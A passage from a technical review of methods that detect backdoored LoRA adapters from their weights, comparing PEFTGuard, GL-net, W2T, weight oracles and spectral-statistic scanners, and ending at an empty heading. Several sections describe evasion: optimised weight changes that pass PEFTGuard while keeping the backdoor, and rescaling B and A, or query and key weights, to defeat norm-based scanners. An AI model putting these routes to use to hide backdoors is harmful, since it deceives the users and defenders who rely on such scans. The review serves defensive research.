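Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause is AdaLoRA's way of varying the rank during training. The weakness of the backdoors could also contribute, since their attack success rate of 11% is far below that of any other group in the collection. Low rank alone is an unlikely explanation, because the LoRA+ adapters also had rank 8. Pitzalis and colleagues also saw a reversal with a very different classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.263 on AdaLoRA when they left AdaLoRA out of its training set.

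### New attacks and a misplaced threshold

A stranger's adapter may well contain an attack the defender has never seen. Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the four text attacks on AG News and tested each classifier on all four. The table gives accuracy, then AUROC.

| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98.3% / 0.996 | 54.3% / 0.851 | 54.3% / 0.892 | 64.3% / 0.965 |
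| RIPPLES | 50.0% / 0.670 | 100% / 1.000 | 50.0% / 0.722 | 50.0% / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 61.3% / 0.845 | 56.7% / 0.828 | 99.3% / 0.998 | 95.3% / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50.0% / 0.718 | 50.0% / 0.795 | 50.0% / 0.849 | 100% / 1.000 |

Of the 12 transfers to a new attack, only Syntactic to StyleBkd has an accuracy above 65%, and six are at exactly 50%. However, the AUROC is above chance in all 12 and sometimes high. For example, the classifier trained on InsertSent ranks a StyleBkd adapter above a benign one 96.5% of the time, but it classifies only 64% of adapters correctly.

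An example with eight adapters shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier scores benign adapters near 0 and adapters with a familiar attack near 1, and flags anything above 0.5. Four benign adapters score 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10. Four adapters with a new attack score only slightly higher overall, at 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30. The backdoored adapter has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. But every score is below 0.5, so the classifier labels all eight adapters benign and its accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.11 would catch three of the four backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

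The classifiers trained on RIPPLES and StyleBkd probably missed nearly every backdoored adapter when their accuracy was 50%. In PADBench, all four AG News attacks share the same benign adapters, and both classifiers had recognised benign adapters perfectly when tested on their own attack. If they did so again, they could only score 50% by missing every backdoored adapter. By the same reasoning, the classifier trained on InsertSent caught only about 30% of the StyleBkd adapters. Missed backdoors are the dangerous errors for a user, because the scanner passes the adapter without any warning.

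Choosing a threshold of 0.11 in the example is easy only because the labels are known. A defender who faces an unknown attack has no labelled examples of it. MNTD avoids needing them by using the median score of its training models as the threshold, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). That works if new models score much like the training models, but here they don't. Pitzalis and colleagues set their thresholds using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set, and warn that the resulting accuracy doesn't describe real use.

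A defender could instead choose the threshold from benign adapters alone, for example so that it flags 1% of them. This needs no knowledge of the attack, and in the example it would give a threshold just above 0.10. However, it needs a large set of known benign adapters that resemble the ones strangers upload. Sun and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Training on several attacks at once

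Sun and colleagues recovered much of the loss with three changes. They trained on three attacks at once and held out the fourth. They added contrastive training, which pulls the classifier's internal representations of adapters together when their labels match and pushes them apart when their labels differ. This should cluster backdoored adapters from the three training attacks, and adapters with the fourth attack may land nearby. Finally, they trained three classifiers on the same data and averaged their weights into a single model, which they call model fusion.

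| Held-out attack | Best accuracy after training on one other attack | Accuracy after the repair | AUROC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 61.3% | 93% | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 56.7% | 90% | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 54.3% | 91% | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 95.3% | 95% | 0.989 |

The improvement is large for three of the four attacks. The exception is StyleBkd, where accuracy is no higher than with a classifier trained on Syntactic alone, although a defender would not have known to pick that attack for training. The repair modestly lowers accuracy on attacks in the training set, to between 93% and 100%.

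With the Syntactic attack held out, contrastive training on three attacks without fusion gave an AUROC of 0.972 but an accuracy of 68%. Fusion without contrastive training gave an AUROC of 0.936 and an accuracy of 74%. Together they gave 0.993 and 91%. The ranking was therefore already very good without fusion, and fusion mainly improved the match between the scores and the threshold. Sun and colleagues do not explain why averaging three classifiers should have this effect, so it is unclear whether it would also work for an attack less like the other three.

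All four attacks in this test share a dataset, base model, rank and set of benign adapters, but an unknown author's adapter could differ in all of these at once. The ranking may also depend on how long the classifier trains. When Pitzalis and colleagues limited training to 24 hours, PEFTGuard's AUROC was only 0.80 to 0.88 on the same four held-out attacks.

Even a detector with 91% accuracy would be hard to use at scale. If its error rate is the same for benign and backdoored adapters, the false positive rate is 9%, or about 18,000 false alarms on the hub of 200,000 adapters imagined earlier.

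### Adapters altered to evade the classifier

Anyone can download PADBench and the PEFTGuard code, so an attacker can train a copy of the detector and alter an adapter until the copy classifies it as clean. Sun and colleagues tested this with backdoored IMDB adapters for Llama-2-7B, assuming a strong attacker who trains the copy on the same data and with the same settings as the original detector. They made small changes to the adapters' weights, either random or optimised against the copy. The table shows some of the results.

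| Alteration | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Adapters that evade PEFTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0% |
| Random noise, moderate | 0.947 | 0.988 | 0% |
| Random noise, strong | 0.646 | 0.793 | 0% |
| Optimised, one method, weak | 0.971 | 0.983 | 16% |
| Optimised, same method, medium | 0.971 | 0.791 | 65% |
| Optimised, same method, strong | 0.969 | 0.455 | 100% |
| Optimised, another method, weak | 0.971 | 0.940 | 34% |

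Adding random noise to a backdoored adapter never helped it evade PEFTGuard, even when the noise was strong enough to ruin the adapter. But Sun and colleagues give no figures for benign adapters with the same noise, so PEFTGuard may be flagging any noisy adapter, with or without a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues conclude that evading detection through optimised changes greatly harms the adapter and so is "a considerable cost to the adversary". Some of their results support this. In one case, 92% of the altered adapters evaded detection, but clean accuracy fell to 0.449 and attack success to 0.139, making the adapters useless to the attacker.

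Other results do not support it. At the medium setting in the table, 65% of the adapters evaded PEFTGuard, clean accuracy was unchanged, and the average attack success rate was still 0.79. At the strong setting, every adapter evaded detection and clean accuracy fell by only 0.002. The backdoor then worked on less than half of triggered inputs, but a benign adapter gives the attacker's answer on only 4.6% of them.

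The average of 0.79 covers all the altered adapters, so the ones that evaded might in principle be those whose backdoors had stopped working. The numbers rule this out. Suppose that the 35% that PEFTGuard caught had perfect backdoors, the most extreme case. The other 65% must then still average

$$\frac{0.791 - 0.35 \times 1}{0.65} \approx 0.68.$$

The same calculation for the last row gives at least 0.82 for the 34% that evaded detection. An attacker also only has to upload one altered adapter that passes. At an evasion rate of 34%, finding one takes about three attempts on average.

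The robustness claim is therefore only partly supported. PEFTGuard makes evasion by guesswork harder, but an attacker with a good copy of it can evade it while keeping the adapter useful and most of the backdoor intact. A detector trained on a private collection of adapters would be harder to copy, though Sun and colleagues did not measure how much this would help. They also tested only changes made after training, so their results don't cover an attacker who trains an adapter from the start to look benign. Xu and colleagues designed MNTD to handle such an attacker by choosing part of the detector at random at scan time. It kept an AUROC of around 0.90 against an attacker who knew the rest of the system.

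### Removing a backdoor after finding it

A defender who finds a backdoored adapter may want to clean it instead of discarding it. Sun and colleagues tried three ways to clean an IMDB adapter for Llama-2-7B that had a clean accuracy of 96.9% and an attack success rate of 100%.

Further fine-tuning on 5,000 clean reviews cut attack success to 9.8% and accuracy to 93.9%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, removed the backdoor completely but cut accuracy to 64.6%. It also requires examples containing the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. Fine-mixing, which mixes the suspect weights with those of the clean base model and then fine-tunes on clean data, gave the best balance. It left attack success at 7.2%, close to the 4.6% of a benign adapter, and accuracy at 96.1%.

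Unlike PEFTGuard itself, all three methods require data for the adapter's task. The results also come from one attack on one dataset, with the same trigger sentence every time.

### One classifier for each base-model shape

PEFTGuard's input has a fixed size, so a classifier for one base model generally can't process adapters for another. The tensor for Llama-2-7B measures 64 × 4096 × 4096, while Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and a width of 5120, so its tensor measures 80 × 5120 × 5120. Llama-3-8B matches Llama-2-7B in depth and width, but its value projection has only 1024 outputs. Even for one base model, an adapter that changes four projections per layer yields twice as many matrices as one that changes two. The high accuracies across seven language models therefore come from separately trained classifiers.

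Earlier meta-classifiers had a similar limitation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one that works only for models with a fixed number of features, and another that can also handle models with a different depth or number of neurons. Sun and colleagues shrank the tensors of different base models to a common size and report that detection remained strong, but they give no figures. They leave open whether such a classifier would work on a base model absent from its training set.

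Until someone shows that it does, a defender has to make new training adapters for each shape. If 100 per shape are enough, as they were on the harder toxic set, covering 20 shapes would take 2,000 adapters, and the defender would have to plant backdoors in half of them. Each popular new model with a different shape would require another 100.

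## Factorization symmetry and classifiers built to ignore it

A classifier that read $B$ and $A$ directly would need far less memory than PEFTGuard, which reads their product. However, infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product, so such a classifier could give different verdicts on two files that have exactly the same effect on the base model.

### One adapter, infinitely many files

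Take any $r \times r$ matrix $R$ that has an inverse, $R^{-1}$. Replace $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$. The product stays the same:

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = B(RR^{-1})A = BA$$

The model's output depends only on the product, so both files produce the same model, apart from tiny rounding errors. The invertible $r \times r$ matrices form a group called GL($r$), so this freedom to rewrite an adapter is its GL($r$) symmetry. At rank 16, $R$ has 256 entries, and each projection can have its own $R$. An adapter that changes 64 projections therefore has 16,384 adjustable numbers that don't affect the model.

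At rank 1, $R$ is a single nonzero number. With $R = 10$, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}20\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of $B$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) grows from 2 to 20, and the norm of $A$ shrinks from 3.16 to 0.316. The ratio of $B$'s norm to $A$'s therefore rises from 0.63 to 63. A scanner that flags any ratio above 10 would flag the second file but not the first, although the two adapters behave identically.

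An attacker would instead rewrite a flagged file until it passes. This takes one small matrix multiplication per projection, needs no data and leaves the backdoor equally effective. By contrast, the alterations that Sun and colleagues optimised against PEFTGuard usually weakened the backdoor at least a little. Norm ratios do appear in published work. For example, Lelle lists the logarithm of this ratio among the features of a weight scanner, along with others that $R$ cannot change, such as the norm of $BA$.

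At higher ranks, $R$ can also mix the columns of $B$. The first column of $B$ then has no meaning by itself, because another file for the same adapter can have a completely different first column. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) makes this point about methods that rate the importance of an adapter's individual components, which must fix $R$ before their ratings are meaningful.

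In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) proved the converse, that if two pairs of full-rank matrices have the same product, some $R$ turns one pair into the other. GL($r$) therefore accounts for all the ambiguity in how a file can store a given product. The same symmetry applies to LoRA+, which changes only the training, and to the $B$ and $A$ of a DoRA adapter. It doesn't affect DoRA's extra vector of column lengths, so a scanner can read that vector directly.

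### The scaling constant

The scaling constant $\alpha/r$ allows another kind of rewrite. Dividing $B$ by 10 and multiplying $\alpha$ by 10 in the configuration file leaves the update unchanged but makes $BA$ and all its singular values ten times smaller. No choice of $R$ changes $BA$, so a scanner that fully accounts for $R$ can still misjudge an adapter's strength if it ignores $\alpha$.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) includes the constant in its formula for an adapted matrix, while Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, and Pitzalis and colleagues write the update as $BA$ alone. Omitting the constant does no harm within a collection that uses one rank and one value of $\alpha$, because every update is then off by the same factor. Han and colleagues, for example, used $\alpha = 27$ at rank 8 for all the image adapters they trained, a factor of 3.375. On a hub, $\alpha$ varies between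 adapters, so the missing factor can differ too. Statistics that use only each singular value's share of the total, such as entropy, are unaffected because the constant cancels out.

### Ways to remove the ambiguity

The table compares several possible inputs to a classifier. The last column estimates the number of basic operations needed to preprocess one rank-16, 4096 × 4096 update, ignoring constant factors.

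| Input to the classifier | Unchanged by $R$? | Information lost | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw $B$ and $A$ | No | None | 0.13 million |
| $B$ and $A$, rotated to match a template | Only for rotations and reflections | None | 2.1 million |
| Singular values of $BA$ | Yes | All directions | 2.1 million |
| Full product $BA$ | Yes | None | 268 million |
| $B$ and $A$, in a network that respects the symmetry | Yes | Whatever the network learns to discard | 0.13 million |
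| Canonical form from QR and SVD | Yes, with fixed conventions | None | 2.1 million |

Forming the full product, as PEFTGuard does, is the simplest solution but needs the most computing resources. Putterman and colleagues timed their methods on adapters sized for the GPT-3 family, whose largest model has 175 billion weights. The classifier that used full products ran out of memory on the largest adapters. The other methods needed less than a second of preprocessing per adapter.

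Singular values take little compute to calculate and do not depend on $R$. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, and Pitzalis and colleagues build backdoor detectors on them. But singular values measure only the strength of an update, not its direction. In an example from Putterman and colleagues, reversing the sign of every entry in $B$ reverses the whole update and can ruin the model, but leaves the singular values unchanged.

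Rotating adapters toward a template partly solves the problem. Putterman and colleagues pick one adapter from the training set as the template and rotate every other adapter's $B$ and $A$ to match it as closely as possible. This cancels any rotation in $R$ but no stretching. In the rank-1 example, rotation can only keep or flip the signs, so it cannot restore the file with the larger $B$ to its original form.

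Their main proposal, GL-net, builds the symmetry into the classifier. The network multiplies $B$ from the left by a learned matrix $\Phi$, and $A$ from the right by a learned matrix $\Psi$. It then multiplies the two results together, and $R$ disappears:

$$(\Phi BR)(R^{-1}A\Psi) = \Phi BA\Psi$$

$\Phi$ has about 32 rows and $\Psi$ about 32 columns, so the result has 1,024 entries and the network never has to form $BA$. An ordinary small network makes the prediction from those entries, and training adjusts $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ to keep what is useful for the task. One disadvantage is that the classifier needs this special structure. Han and colleagues wanted to use a standard transformer instead, so they removed the ambiguity from the data.

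### A canonical form by QR and SVD

A canonical form is one standard way to write each adapter, so that all its equivalent files become the same input. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of $BA$ is a natural choice because it depends only on the product. Computing it from the full product is slow, but the QR decomposition provides a shortcut.

QR decomposition writes a tall matrix as the product of two others. The first has perpendicular columns of length 1, and the second is a small triangular matrix, called $T$ here because $R$ is already in use. The procedure is:

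1. Decompose both factors: $B = Q_B T_B$ and $A^{\top} = Q_A T_A$.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get $M = T_B T_A^{\top}$, which has only $r$ rows and $r$ columns.
3. Compute the SVD of $M$, written $M = \hat{U}\Sigma\hat{V}^{\top}$. The entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values of $BA$.
4. Recover the output directions as $Q_B\hat{U}$ and the input directions as $Q_A\hat{V}$.

Substituting the first step into the product shows why this works:

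$$BA = Q_B T_B T_A^{\top} Q_A^{\top} = Q_B M Q_A^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $Q_B$ maps a vector with $r$ entries into a larger space without changing its length, and $Q_A^{\top}$ also preserves length within the space of the adapter's input directions. Only $M$ changes lengths, so it has the same nonzero singular values as $BA$. Multiplying these values by $\alpha/r$ gives the singular values of the actual update. At rank 16, $M$ has 256 entries, however large the base model is.

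In the rank-1 example, $T_B$ is the length of $B$ and $T_A$ is the length of $A$. The first file gives $M = 2 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 6.32$, and the second gives $M = 20 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 6.32$. At higher ranks, $R$ may change $M$ but cannot change the singular values.

Han and colleagues measured a typical time of 0.78 milliseconds per update with this shortcut and 73 milliseconds with direct SVD, which makes the shortcut about 93 times faster. The two methods' singular values agreed to within a few parts per million. Pitzalis and colleagues apply the same shortcut to each attention head separately.

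The canonical form still doesn't fix the signs of each component's input and output directions. Reversing both directions leaves the component unchanged because the two minus signs cancel, so a rank-16 update has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, equally valid versions. Han and colleagues resolve this with a fixed rule for choosing signs.

Equal singular values cause a harder problem because they don't determine a unique pair of directions. Suppose an update multiplies every vector in a plane by 5. Its two directions could be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, or any other perpendicular pair, and a rule about signs does not select one. Training rarely produces exactly equal values, but when two values are very close, a small rounding error can rotate their directions. The singular values are still unique, so detectors that use only these values are unaffected.

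Han and colleagues tested the canonical form by rewriting adapters with random matrices $R$ of increasing strength. With the canonical form as input, the classifier's internal representation barely changed and its predictions stayed largely the same, whereas both changed sharply with raw $B$ and $A$.

Putting each update in canonical form does not account for every way to rewrite a model without changing its behaviour. *Interfaces and Modules* points out that an attention head's value and output matrices also affect the model only through their product. An adapter that changes both matrices could therefore include extra changes that cancel out. These would give each update a new canonical form and new singular values but leave the model's behaviour the same. Han and colleagues' method treats each matrix separately, so it would not recognise the original and altered adapters as equivalent.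 Neither would a detector that forms the full product of $B$ and $A$.

### What the classifiers could predict

Putterman and colleagues trained three collections of adapters:

- 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained to draw one celebrity from CelebA, a set of labelled face photographs
- 2,046 adapters for the same model, each trained on images from some of the ten classes in Imagenette, a small set of photographs of dissimilar objects
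- 2,000 adapters for a Qwen2 language model with 1.5 billion weights, each trained on science questions from some of the sources in a dataset called ARC

They then trained classifiers to predict facts about each adapter from its weights. The table's last row gives the share of the variation in test scores that the predictions explain, and the other rows give accuracy.

| What the classifier predicts | Raw $B$ and $A$ | Singular values | Full product | GL-net |
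|---|---|---|---|---|
| The celebrity's attributes, such as facial hair | 72.4% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Which Imagenette classes were in the training data | 49.6% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| How many Imagenette classes there were | 20.9% | 73.1% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Which sources the science questions came from | 51.6% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| The language model's score on a science test | 0.107 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.987 |

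The classifier that took raw matrices as input was the worst on every task, usually by a wide margin. On a further task, predicting how well an image model follows its prompts, it did no better than guessing, while GL-net's error was about one-ninth as large.

Rotating the matrices toward a template recovered much of the lost accuracy on the image tasks, reaching 87.2% on the celebrity's attributes and 87.8% on the Imagenette classes. This suggests that differences in rotation cause most of the confusion among adapters from one laboratory, perhaps because similar training gives $B$ and $A$ similar relative sizes. An attacker who rescales the matrices would undo that advantage.

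Singular values were the best input for predicting how much data an adapter was trained on, and almost as good as any for predicting test scores. They were much worse for identifying what the images showed, which seems to require the directions of the update as well as its strength. A backdoor might leave traces in either the strength or the directions. No method identified the sources of the science questions with more than 62.5% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Small differences in a language model's training data can therefore be hard to detect from its adapter, and a backdoor may need only a small share of poisoned examples.

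Han and colleagues' W2T (Weight-to-Token) combines the two directions and singular value of each component of the canonical form into a vector. One transformer combines the components of each matrix, and a second combines the matrices. They tested it on larger collections, all at rank 8, against three standard networks that read the raw matrices and against GL-net. The table gives the AUROC for predicting attributes of the training data.

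| Collection | Adapters | Best raw-weight network | GL-net | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 10,177 | 0.607 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 11,788 | 0.504 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Short texts labelled by emotion (GoEmotions) | 20,000 | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.613 |

The first two collections are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the third is for Llama-3.2-3B. Again, the raw-weight networks did little better than chance, except on faces. W2T's lead over GL-net was negligible on faces and larger on the other two. The emotion task was difficult even for W2T, probably because each adapter was trained on only one text.

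On another 10,000 Llama adapters, W2T predicted each adapter's accuracy on a science test with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for the best raw-weight network and 0.43 for GL-net. When Han and colleagues gave W2T's transformers raw matrices instead of the canonical form, its results on faces fell almost to the level of the raw-weight networks, so the canonical form accounts for most of the improvement.

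W2T also worked on a closely related base model. After training on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had an AUROC of 0.892 on adapters for version 1.5, almost the same as the 0.893 of a classifier trained on version 1.5 adapters. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well W2T transfers between base models with different shapes, which is the harder problem for PEFTGuard.

Neither group tested its classifier on backdoors. Putterman and colleagues mention detecting harmful fine-tunes as a possible use, and Han and colleagues advise against treating such tools as a final judgment on a model's safety. Their results show that raw matrices are a poor input for a scanner, but they don't show how well GL-net or W2T would find a backdoor.

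### Latent spaces of adapters

Grävinghoff and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, rather than a classifier for one property. The autoencoder learned without labels from 8,192 rank-1 adapters, each trained to make the same image generator draw one synthetic face. Each compressed adapter is a point in what they call a latent space.

Nearby points in the latent space correspond to similar adapters, and some directions have a clear meaning. When Grävinghoff and colleagues moved an adapter along one direction, the face gradually went bald and otherwise stayed much the same. Adding random noise in the latent space produced distorted but recognisable faces, whereas adding comparable noise to the adapter's own weights reduced the images to texture. They also fitted adapters of ranks 1 and 2 into one latent space by padding the smaller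 ones.

The edit that made faces bald worked about equally well on the raw weights, despite the symmetry. This is probably because the symmetry is very limited at rank 1, where $R$ is a single number for each matrix, and because adapters made with one recipe have similar scales.

A defender might look for unusual adapters in a latent space of ordinary ones, but Grävinghoff and colleagues studied image generation, not security. Their autoencoder reads $A$ and $B$ directly, so nothing in its design ensures that a rewritten file maps to the same point as the original, a problem that a canonical form would remove.

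### Weight Oracles and backdoors in tiny models

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tested a general weight reader on backdoors in complete miniature transformers rather than adapters. Their oracle, the language model Qwen 2.5 3B, receives the rows of another model's weight matrices along with a question in plain English, such as whether the model has dead neurons. Kabra and colleagues trained it on about 4,400 small models. Most had deliberate oddities such as amplified matrices, added noise or dead neurons, and none counted as backdoored. To score a new model, the oracle answers 13 questions about signs of unusual weights, and a program combines the answers.

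The oracle's AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs on 50 clean models and 50 models backdoored with a standard attack. On a mixture of four attacks, it was 0.81. The table compares the oracle with two simple statistics: the overall weight norm, and a score that combines the size of the value and output matrices with how strongly a single direction dominates them.

| Attack | Oracle | Value and output score | Overall norm |
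|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger at the start of the input | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.410 |
| Trained to keep the simple statistics normal | 0.822 | 0.802 | 0.396 |
| Trigger at the end, which mostly bypasses attention | 0.744 | 0.516 | 0.475 |
| Much weaker backdoor training | 0.774 | 0.445 | 0.595 |

The value and output score beats the oracle on the standard attack but is close to chance on two of the others. The oracle never scores below 0.74. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect benefits more from that consistency than from the best result on one attack.

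The attacks may be less new to the oracle than they seem, because some of the models it was trained on had learned to choose a fixed class whenever a particular token appeared, at any position. Kabra and colleagues count this as a benign shortcut but acknowledge that it is the closest training example to a backdoor. The shortcut is hard to distinguish from the backdoors in the test, which all use a single-token trigger and a single target class. Triggers based on topics, styles or longer phrases remain untested.

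The false positive rate is also high. The oracle flagged 20% of the clean models in order to catch 94% of the backdoored ones. At that rate, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms on the imagined hub.

Each test model has only about 2,000 weights, excluding embeddings. A rank-16 adapter for the query and value projections of Llama-2-7B has 8.4 million, and Kabra and colleagues expect feeding every weight to the oracle to become impractical beyond a few million. They suggest compressing the weights first, perhaps with a low-rank decomposition, but have not tested whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

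Because the oracle reads raw weights, symmetry is a problem here too. One of its questions compares the size of the value and output matrices with that of the query and key matrices. As *Interfaces and Modules* notes, a head's query and key matrices affect the model only through their product. An attacker could multiply the key weights and biases by 10 and divide the query weights and biases by 10, which would change the correct answer to that question without changing the model's behaviour. None of the four attacks does this.

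## Spectral statistics from one layer of an adapter

The singular values of an update don't depend on how the update is factored into $B$ and $A$, so they are a natural basis for a scanner. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a very small scanner that reads a single layer of an adapter, reduces it to 20 numbers and combines them with learned weights. It made no errors in tests on three families of language models, but the tests don't show whether it detects backdoors or some other difference between the backdoored and clean adapters.

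The detector is based on the hypothesis that a backdoor is a much simpler rule than an ordinary task. Learning to solve mathematics problems takes many different adjustments to the weights, whereas a backdoor may only have to produce the answer "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears. A single direction of the update could produce most of that behaviour, with an input direction that responds to the trigger and an output direction that favours the attacker's answer. The largest singular value would then be much larger than the others.

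### The five statistics

Let $\Delta W$ have singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$, and let $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ be each value's share of their sum. Let $w$ be an entry of $\Delta W$, and let $\bar w$ be the mean of all entries.

| Statistic | Formula | Expected effect of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | Higher |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$ | Higher |
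| Energy concentration | $\sigma_1 / \sum_i \sigma_i$ | Higher |
| Spectral entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | Lower |
| Kurtosis | $\operatorname{mean}[(w-\bar w)^4] \,/\, \operatorname{mean}[(w-\bar w)^2]^2$ | Higher |

Kurtosis is high when a few entries are extreme and the rest are small. It is 3 for normally distributed entries, though some definitions subtract 3 so that the normal case is zero. The singular values determine the other four statistics but not kurtosis, because rotating an update's directions changes its entries without changing its singular values.

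Take two updates whose singular values are (8, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 2, 2). Both sets add up to 10, so the energy concentration is 8/10 = 0.8 for the first and 3/10 = 0.3 for the second. The entropies are

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64$$

$$-(2 \times 0.3\ln 0.3 + 2 \times 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.37$$

The zero in the first set contributes nothing. Four equal values would give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the second update is spread almost as evenly as possible. (These entropies use natural logarithms. In bits, the unit of the earlier example, they are 0.92 and 1.97.)

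The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm measure strength, which also depends on training length and the scaling constant $\alpha/r$. The other three measure shape, but concentration and entropy depend on rank. Entropy can't exceed $\ln r$, which is 2.08 at rank 8 and 2.77 at rank 16. A rank-1 update always has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, with or without a backdoor. A threshold fitted to rank-16 adapters could therefore make a harmless adapter of lower rank look suspicious.

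### From an adapter to a verdict

The current version of the detector works as follows:

1. Take the updates to the query, key, value and output projections in layer 21.
2. Compute the five statistics for each, using the QR shortcut for the singular values. This gives 20 numbers.
3. Standardise each number by subtracting its mean over a set of calibration adapters and dividing by its standard deviation there.
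4. Feed the standardised numbers $z$ to a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}z + b)}}$$

5. Flag the adapter if its score is above a threshold chosen on the calibration set.

Here $w$ is the list of 20 learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant, so the classifier has 21 parameters. It works without running the base model or the adapter.

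Each base model needs its own detector, calibrated on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. The benign adapters were trained on eight public datasets of instructions, mathematics, code and language-understanding questions. Half of the backdoored adapters respond to a rare token and half to a contextual trigger (a specific phrase or pattern). Poisoned examples make up 1%, 3% or 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data.

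Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 Qwen, Llama and Gemma adapters to see whether one detector could cover all three families. They averaged each of the five statistics over all of an adapter's matrices and measured how similar the resulting lists were between adapters, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model and −0.154 between adapters for different models. Backdoors shifted the averages consistently within each family, but the backdoored adapters of all three families did not cluster together.

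### Results on three model families

For each family, the test set had 50 new benign adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. The detector classified all of them correctly.

The single statistic that best separated the two groups differed between model families, as did the projection it came from. Kurtosis, for example, was highly informative for some models and less so for others. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take this as a reason to keep all 20 numbers. It also means that a defender can't rely on a simple rule, such as "flag high kurtosis", to work across base models.

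A separate experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested the hypothesis more directly. The output projection adds to the representation the model uses to pick its next token, so its strongest output direction can be converted into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for variants of "HACK" among the 20 highest-scoring tokens and recorded the position of the first one, or 21 if there was none. Benign adapters averaged 21.0. Backdoored adapters averaged 4.75 with 5% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 20.35 with 1%.

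With enough poisoning, the leading direction points toward the attacker's answer. At 1% poisoning it rarely does, yet the detector caught every adapter in the test sets that was poisoned at that level. The signal at 1% must come from somewhere else, perhaps another projection or a difference unrelated to the backdoor.

The choice of layer 21 and rank 16 comes from a sweep over several layers and ranks. Each combination received a separability score, which is the average of four measures, each rescaled so that the worst combination tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. It is not an accuracy. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. At layer 21, rank 8 scored 0.61 and rank 32 scored 0.75. Only one of the four measures, the size of $\Delta W$, comes from the weights. The others measure how well the model's activations separate benign from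 backdoored adapters. The sweep supports taking the statistics from a late layer, but it doesn't show that a detector calibrated at rank 16 would work on adapters of rank 8 or 32.

For the sweep, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues distinguish the layer they fine-tuned from "non-finetuned layers", which suggests that each adapter changed only one layer. If the main collection was made in the same way, the whole backdoor was in the layer that the detector examines. Adapters on a hub typically change many layers, so layer 21 might contain only a small part of a backdoor, or none of it.

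### The first version

The study's first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama-3.2-3B and used five features instead of 20. It summed the four projections' updates into one matrix and computed each statistic once. Kurtosis (0.452) and energy concentration (0.353) had the largest weights, and entropy (0.042) had the smallest. The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 benign adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones, an accuracy of 97%. The abstract reports "less than 2% false positives", but one false positive in 50 is exactly 2%.

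One detail that makes this version hard to reproduce is the sum of the four updates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the query and output updates have 3,072 rows, while the key and value updates have 1,024, so they can't be added without a further step that the paper doesn't describe. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) gives a total of about 352 million entries for the query and value updates in the 28 layers of the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which matches these sizes.

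The second is a worked example of a backdoored adapter. Its largest singular value is 8.5 and its energy concentration is 0.92, so its singular values add up to 8.5/0.92 ≈ 9.2. Its Frobenius norm is given as 12.3, but a Frobenius norm can never exceed the sum of the singular values (the first update in the calculation above has a norm of 8.12 and a sum of 10). Either at least one of the numbers is wrong or they come from different matrices.

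The current version treats each projection separately, which avoids the problem with the sum. Its perfect scores are a modest improvement on the first version's 97%, which reflected only three errors.

### Evidence on the hypothesis from elsewhere

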